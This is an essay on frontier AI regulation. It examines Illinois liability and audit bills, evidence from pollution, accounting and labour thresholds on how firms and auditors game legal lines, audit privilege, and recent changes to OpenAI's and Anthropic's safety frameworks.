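Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would instead have limited developers' liability. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and followed the protocol before releasing its model, would not be liable for a critical harm unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It could skip these steps and still qualify if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference between the model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

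A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human involvement. Unlike similar thresholds in other laws, which increase what a developer owes, this one would reduce it. If a careless developer's model contributed to 99 deaths, the victims' families could sue for negligence, but at 100 deaths they would have to prove recklessness. Expected liability in Shavell's model would fall to zero for catastrophes that nobody caused recklessly.

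Proving recklessness usually requires evidence of what people inside the company knew, so plaintiffs would depend even more on discovery. Meanwhile, the developer could point to its website to show that it had published its documents.

The bill also contains a *deemed-compliance* clause, which treats a company as having met one set of requirements because it has accepted another. A developer with a similar safety protocol would qualify for the shield if it agreed to be bound by the EU's code of practice, or if it had a testing agreement with a federal agency. Read literally, the clause means that a company could agree to the EU code, break it, and still claim protection in Illinois, though a court might reject that reading. Another clause would treat compliance with a similar law in another state as compliance with the Illinois one. An early version of California's SB 813 similarly offered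 developers a defence against some injury claims if they had private certification.

Letting companies comply through an equivalent law can sensibly spare them from writing the same report twice. Barring lawsuits on the same grounds is much harder to justify, because a published protocol is little evidence of whether the company was careful, and a lawsuit may be the only way to find out. In 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires audits, instead of SB 3444, which would have shielded companies from lawsuits. The current General Assembly lasts until January 2027, so legislators would have to act quickly to revive the shield before then.

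## How developers and auditors behave near a legal line

A company slightly above a legal threshold may try to get below it, and an auditor who wants to keep a client may report that the company is already below it. Frontier AI laws are too new to show how common this will be, so the best evidence comes from older rules on pollution, company accounts and employment.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

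The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly outside audits of heavily polluting factories since 1996. The factory chooses and pays its auditor, as an AI developer will in Illinois. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Under the existing rules, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, an audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably making up readings.

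The experiment covered 473 factories. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the rules:

- They assigned the auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning the factory.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

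Under the old rules, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit and only 7% above it. Engineers who measured the same factories found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was complying.

The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors. Auditors still reported some false readings under the new rules, putting 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' measurements.

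Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Part of that difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300.

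The worst polluters made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Penalties explain why these factories cut the most. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. More honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad result was likely to bring a severe penalty. This is discouraging for Illinois, where a bad audit report brings no penalty by itself.

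The reform also did little about factories that avoided audits. In the first year, 70% of factories under the new rules and 74% under the old ones submitted a report, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the factories that didn't report had closed or changed their products, but others disputed that the rule covered them or took the risk of not complying. Better audits may likewise do little to reveal an AI developer that never admits crossing a scope threshold.

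### Using the same methods for AI audits

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one mattered. Auditors' pollution readings jumped when the accuracy payments began, which is some evidence that the payments had an effect, but the researchers did not assign them at random.

The Gujarat experiment suggests that small additions to the Illinois rules might achieve little. SB 315 bars a developer from making the auditor's fee depend on the result, but still lets the developer choose the auditor. Gujarat's auditors filed false reports despite a limit on how many years they could serve, which would be an obvious addition to the Illinois rules.

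A state could fairly easily arrange to pay AI auditors centrally through a charge on large developers, which is how New York plans to fund its new AI office. Repeat audits would also be manageable. If ten developers each had a 20% chance of a second audit, the state would need about two repeat audits a year.

Deciding what the second auditor should check would be harder. In Gujarat, both teams measured the same pollutant with the same equipment, so a large gap between their readings suggested error or dishonesty. A second AI auditor could similarly recount the hours of testing a developer had promised, or check that the model on sale was the one that had been tested. But two honest evaluators can reach very different conclusions about what a model can do, so paying auditors to agree on that question might teach them to copy one another.

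Random assignment would also be awkward because few organisations can audit a frontier developer, and each would need months to learn the company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when auditors must learn a client's business. They add that auditors in a market with few firms have more reason to protect their reputations, but recent American experience suggests that this incentive is not enough without oversight.

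Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. They also recommend creating a nonprofit body that would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modeled on the board that Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to oversee the auditors of American public companies.

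### The $75 million line in American company law

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers to assess the controls that keep their company's accounts accurate, and an outside auditor to give an opinion on those controls. Regulators repeatedly delayed the requirement for companies whose *public float*, the market value of the shares held by outsiders, was below $75 million. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted these companies from having to get the auditor's opinion.

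The exemption saves companies a moderate amount of money. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost the exemption. Its sample of 96 companies may not be representative.

In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2008), an early version of a 2009 article, Gao, Wu and Zimmerman asked whether companies stayed small to keep the exemption. They used 6,946 yearly observations from before and after the act to compare exempt companies with slightly larger ones that the rule already covered. The larger companies made a useful comparison because they could hardly escape the rule by shrinking to just under $75 million.

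After the act, exempt companies were 8.5 percentage points more likely than the comparison predicted to have a float below $75 million a year later. They invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. Only a company's float on the last day of its second financial quarter counted. In that quarter, exempt companies also released more bad news and reported lower earnings, which both tend to lower the share price.

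The line may also have affected how companies raised money. Only shares count towards the float, so a company near the limit has a reason to borrow instead of issuing more shares, according to a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2016).

*Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* (Dharmapala 2023) found a smaller effect than the earlier study, using much more data: the floats companies reported from 1993 to 2015. If companies ignore a line, the number of companies at each float should change smoothly across it. Dharmapala therefore fitted a smooth curve to the numbers further from the $75 million line and used it to predict how many companies should be just below the line.

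Until 2002 the prediction was accurate. From 2003 to 2015, Dharmapala expected 1,121 yearly observations between $66 million and $75 million, but there were 151 more, an excess of about 13%. Nearly all of the excess came before 2010. This is surprising because Congress made the exemption permanent that year, which should have made it more valuable. Dharmapala cautions that even if compliance is expensive, companies may not bunch below a line, because manipulating their size costs too much. He still thinks the result casts some doubt on claims that the rule is a heavy burden.

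Manipulation also makes it harder to measure what a rule does. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, found that the rule made companies report earnings more cautiously but reduced the market value of small companies overall. He compared companies just above and just below the line. That comparison misleads if some companies have chosen which side to be on, so, as Dharmapala explains, Iliev used each company's 2002 float to predict its 2004 float. Companies could not have adjusted the earlier figure to avoid a rule that did not yet use the line. A legislature that wants to know later whether its AI audits worked should collect developers' figures before the duty begins.

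### Forty-nine employees in France

Many French labour rules begin at 50 employees. For example, companies that reach that size have had to set up a works council and follow a stricter procedure for large redundancies. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied the effect of these rules in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007.

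Many more firms had 49 employees than 50. The researchers built a model in which better managers run larger firms, then calculated what extra cost of employing people would explain the shortage of firms above the line. That cost was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. The rules also kept some productive firms too small. The researchers estimated the total welfare loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 0.9% if wages could fall freely to offset the cost.

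The loss estimates depend on the model, but the gap at 50 employees is visible in the data without it. The employee numbers came from firms' own tax filings, so some firms with more than 49 workers may have reported 49 or fewer. A legislature would want to know whether firms are holding back from hiring or misreporting their size. Raising the threshold might help firms that are holding back, whereas misreporting calls for inspection.

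### Would AI developers stay below a line?

Nobody could repeat the American or French study for frontier AI. Both needed thousands of companies to show that more than expected were just below the line. Very few companies train frontier models, and most do not publish their training compute. A researcher would instead have to ask why a particular company stopped a training run when it did.

The $500 million revenue threshold will probably change few decisions. Suppose the duties cost $5 million a year and a developer keeps half of each additional dollar of revenue as profit. It would gain by holding its revenue below $500 million only if its revenue would otherwise be less than $510 million. A developer whose revenue rises from $400 million one year to $800 million the next never faces that choice. The French rules do more harm here, because a firm with 49 employees may stay that size for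 years.

A developer just above the revenue threshold could still delay its heavier duties. California and Illinois use revenue from the previous calendar year, so moving a $10 million contract from December to January might postpone those duties by a year. American companies have similarly released bad news shortly before the date used to apply a legal threshold. Accounting rules should limit how often developers can shift revenue this way.

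A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could stay below the compute threshold by stopping at 0.99 × 10^26, about 6% less, and its model would hardly be worse. If this was its largest model, the developer would then be outside all three state acts. This incentive applies mainly to newcomers, because the acts still cover a developer that has already trained a model above the threshold.

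European officials have a better chance than American ones of noticing training runs that end just under a legal threshold, because the AI Office can ask most providers for their training compute. It could look for totals just under 10^25 operations.

Capability thresholds encourage the behaviour seen in Gujarat, because the developer runs the test and may avoid an expensive safeguard if its model scores slightly lower. Repeated scores just below a developer's own thresholds would be a warning sign, but with only a few major models a year, it could take a long time to distinguish a pattern from chance.

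### Does fear of disclosure reduce testing?

A developer can also avoid bad evidence by not looking for it. Suppose a test costs $200,000 and there is a 20% chance that the model has a serious flaw. If the developer doesn't test and the model is flawed, it can expect to pay $2 million in damages. If it tests and finds the flaw, it spends $500,000 on a repair and can expect to pay $1 million in damages, because people harmed by an earlier version can use its records as evidence.

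| Rule | Expected cost of testing | Expected cost of not testing |
|---|---|---|
| Courts can use the test records | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| Courts cannot use the test records | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| Courts can use the records, and not testing doubles the damages a developer expects to pay | $500,000 | $800,000 |

In the first case, the developer saves $100,000 by remaining ignorant. Either keeping the records out of court or making ignorance more expensive would change its decision. A court could make ignorance more expensive by presuming that a developer was careless unless the developer can show that it ran the tests.

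US states and the federal government have tried different ways to encourage companies to look for their own environmental violations. Starting in the 1990s, many states passed laws granting an audit *privilege*, which keeps a voluntary environmental audit out of court, or *immunity*, which removes penalties for violations that a company finds, reports and corrects. The Environmental Protection Agency has opposed privilege. Since 1995, its policy has been to reduce penalties for companies that promptly disclose and correct the violations they find, while still recovering the money they saved by breaking the rules.

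In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied disclosures under the federal policy. Facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, or if they had immunity for what they reported. Both leniency and the fear of being caught therefore seem to encourage disclosure. The study measured how many violations companies reported, not how hard they looked for them, so it is weak evidence that keeping audits out of court would lead to more testing.

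### Should courts be able to use audit findings?

The case for protecting audit findings is strongest when audits are voluntary. Without protection, a careful company that commissions an audit creates evidence against itself that a careless company avoids by skipping one. Protection might also lead staff to speak more openly to auditors, and auditors to describe weaknesses plainly in writing instead of using cautious language or mentioning them only by phone.

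Much of this argument for secrecy no longer applies once the law requires an audit, because the developer can't avoid creating the report. Illinois also requires the developer to publish a redacted version, so secrecy would cover only the redacted passages and the auditor's notes. Those may well be the most useful parts, but the remaining reason to protect them is to encourage candour, and nobody has measured how much protection would help.

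An audit privilege has clear drawbacks. An auditor's warning about skipped tests may be the best evidence that a developer's later safety claims were not made in good faith, and the privilege would keep it from the Attorney General and anyone the model injured. A developer might also send embarrassing material through its auditor to try to protect it. A statute could exclude ordinary logs and emails from the privilege, but the parties would then argue about which documents belonged to the audit.

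Reducing penalties for problems that a developer reports and corrects promptly would lose less evidence. But it would give developers little incentive in California and Illinois, where fines are small compared with what injured people could claim. A legislature can reduce those claims too, but only at the victims' expense. Reduced penalties would be a stronger incentive in Europe, where fines can be far larger.

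Brundage and colleagues propose narrower protection, with "targeted safe harbors" for people who research or audit AI safety in good faith, provided auditors follow established good practice and the protection leaves no gap in liability. An outside tester could then report a dangerous flaw with less fear of being sued, while the developer remained responsible for the flaw.

### OpenAI's second framework

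Developers can also reduce their legal risk by promising less in the safety framework that SB 53 makes binding.

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its older Preparedness Framework. The new document serves as the safety framework that California requires and as a public summary of the one that the EU code of practice requires. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond the law, and that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties.

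The separation of the two documents could affect enforcement. If OpenAI promised a safeguard only in the Preparedness Framework and then dropped it, California would struggle to argue that the company had broken its legal framework. The state could still invoke SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It could also point out that OpenAI says the two documents together set out its practices, and that the legal framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company decides on releases.

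Some commitments in the new document are specific enough for an outsider to check. OpenAI will publish material changes within 30 days, review the framework at least once a year, and decide every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It also says it encrypts unreleased model weights in storage and in transit.

Other passages give OpenAI more discretion. It "may" seek advice from outside experts, and its safeguards will be "appropriate". It will not release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it decides what is acceptable. OpenAI also says it has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule this out. That is a sensible rule, but OpenAI presents it as an example of past caution and does not clearly promise to follow it again.

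OpenAI kept at least one threshold largely unchanged in the legal document. Its highest level for cyberattacks has nearly the same wording as the Critical level that GPT-6 Astra later reached, so a promise to add safeguards at that level has a fairly clear trigger. But OpenAI sets no levels for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach there exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before release.

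OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the document. Material changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", but no outsider has to approve them.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic made a more important change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. The company had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The condition about competitors fits the reason given in the headline, since a company that pauses alone may lose ground without making the technology any safer.

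The change came less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI's second framework followed about three months later. One would expect this timing if lawyers had advised both companies to limit promises that a state could enforce, but it does not prove that they did. Competition was also intense then, the EU's enforcement powers were due to begin in August, and using a single document for two sets of legal duties is convenient for a company whatever its motives.

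Other facts make it less likely that companies were simply escaping enforcement. Anthropic had supported SB 53, and OpenAI kept its older framework and in August asked California to make the law tougher. It is also unclear whether California could have enforced the pause pledge, because that would depend on whether Anthropic had made its Responsible Scaling Policy part of the framework it published under the act.

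Comparing many promises before and after the law would give better evidence. If developers mostly removed commitments that an outsider could check and kept the vague ones, fear of enforcement would be the likelier explanation. The pause pledge alone cannot settle this because it was both unusually definite and potentially very expensive, so a developer trying to avoid either enforcement or expense would have made it one of the first promises to drop.

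A legislature could respond by making every public safety promise enforceable, wherever a developer publishes it, but developers could then avoid the risk by not making voluntary promises. Setting minimum commitments in law, as the FRONTIER Act would allow a federal official to do, would prevent developers from promising almost nothing in the document the law requires. They could still promise more in a separate document.
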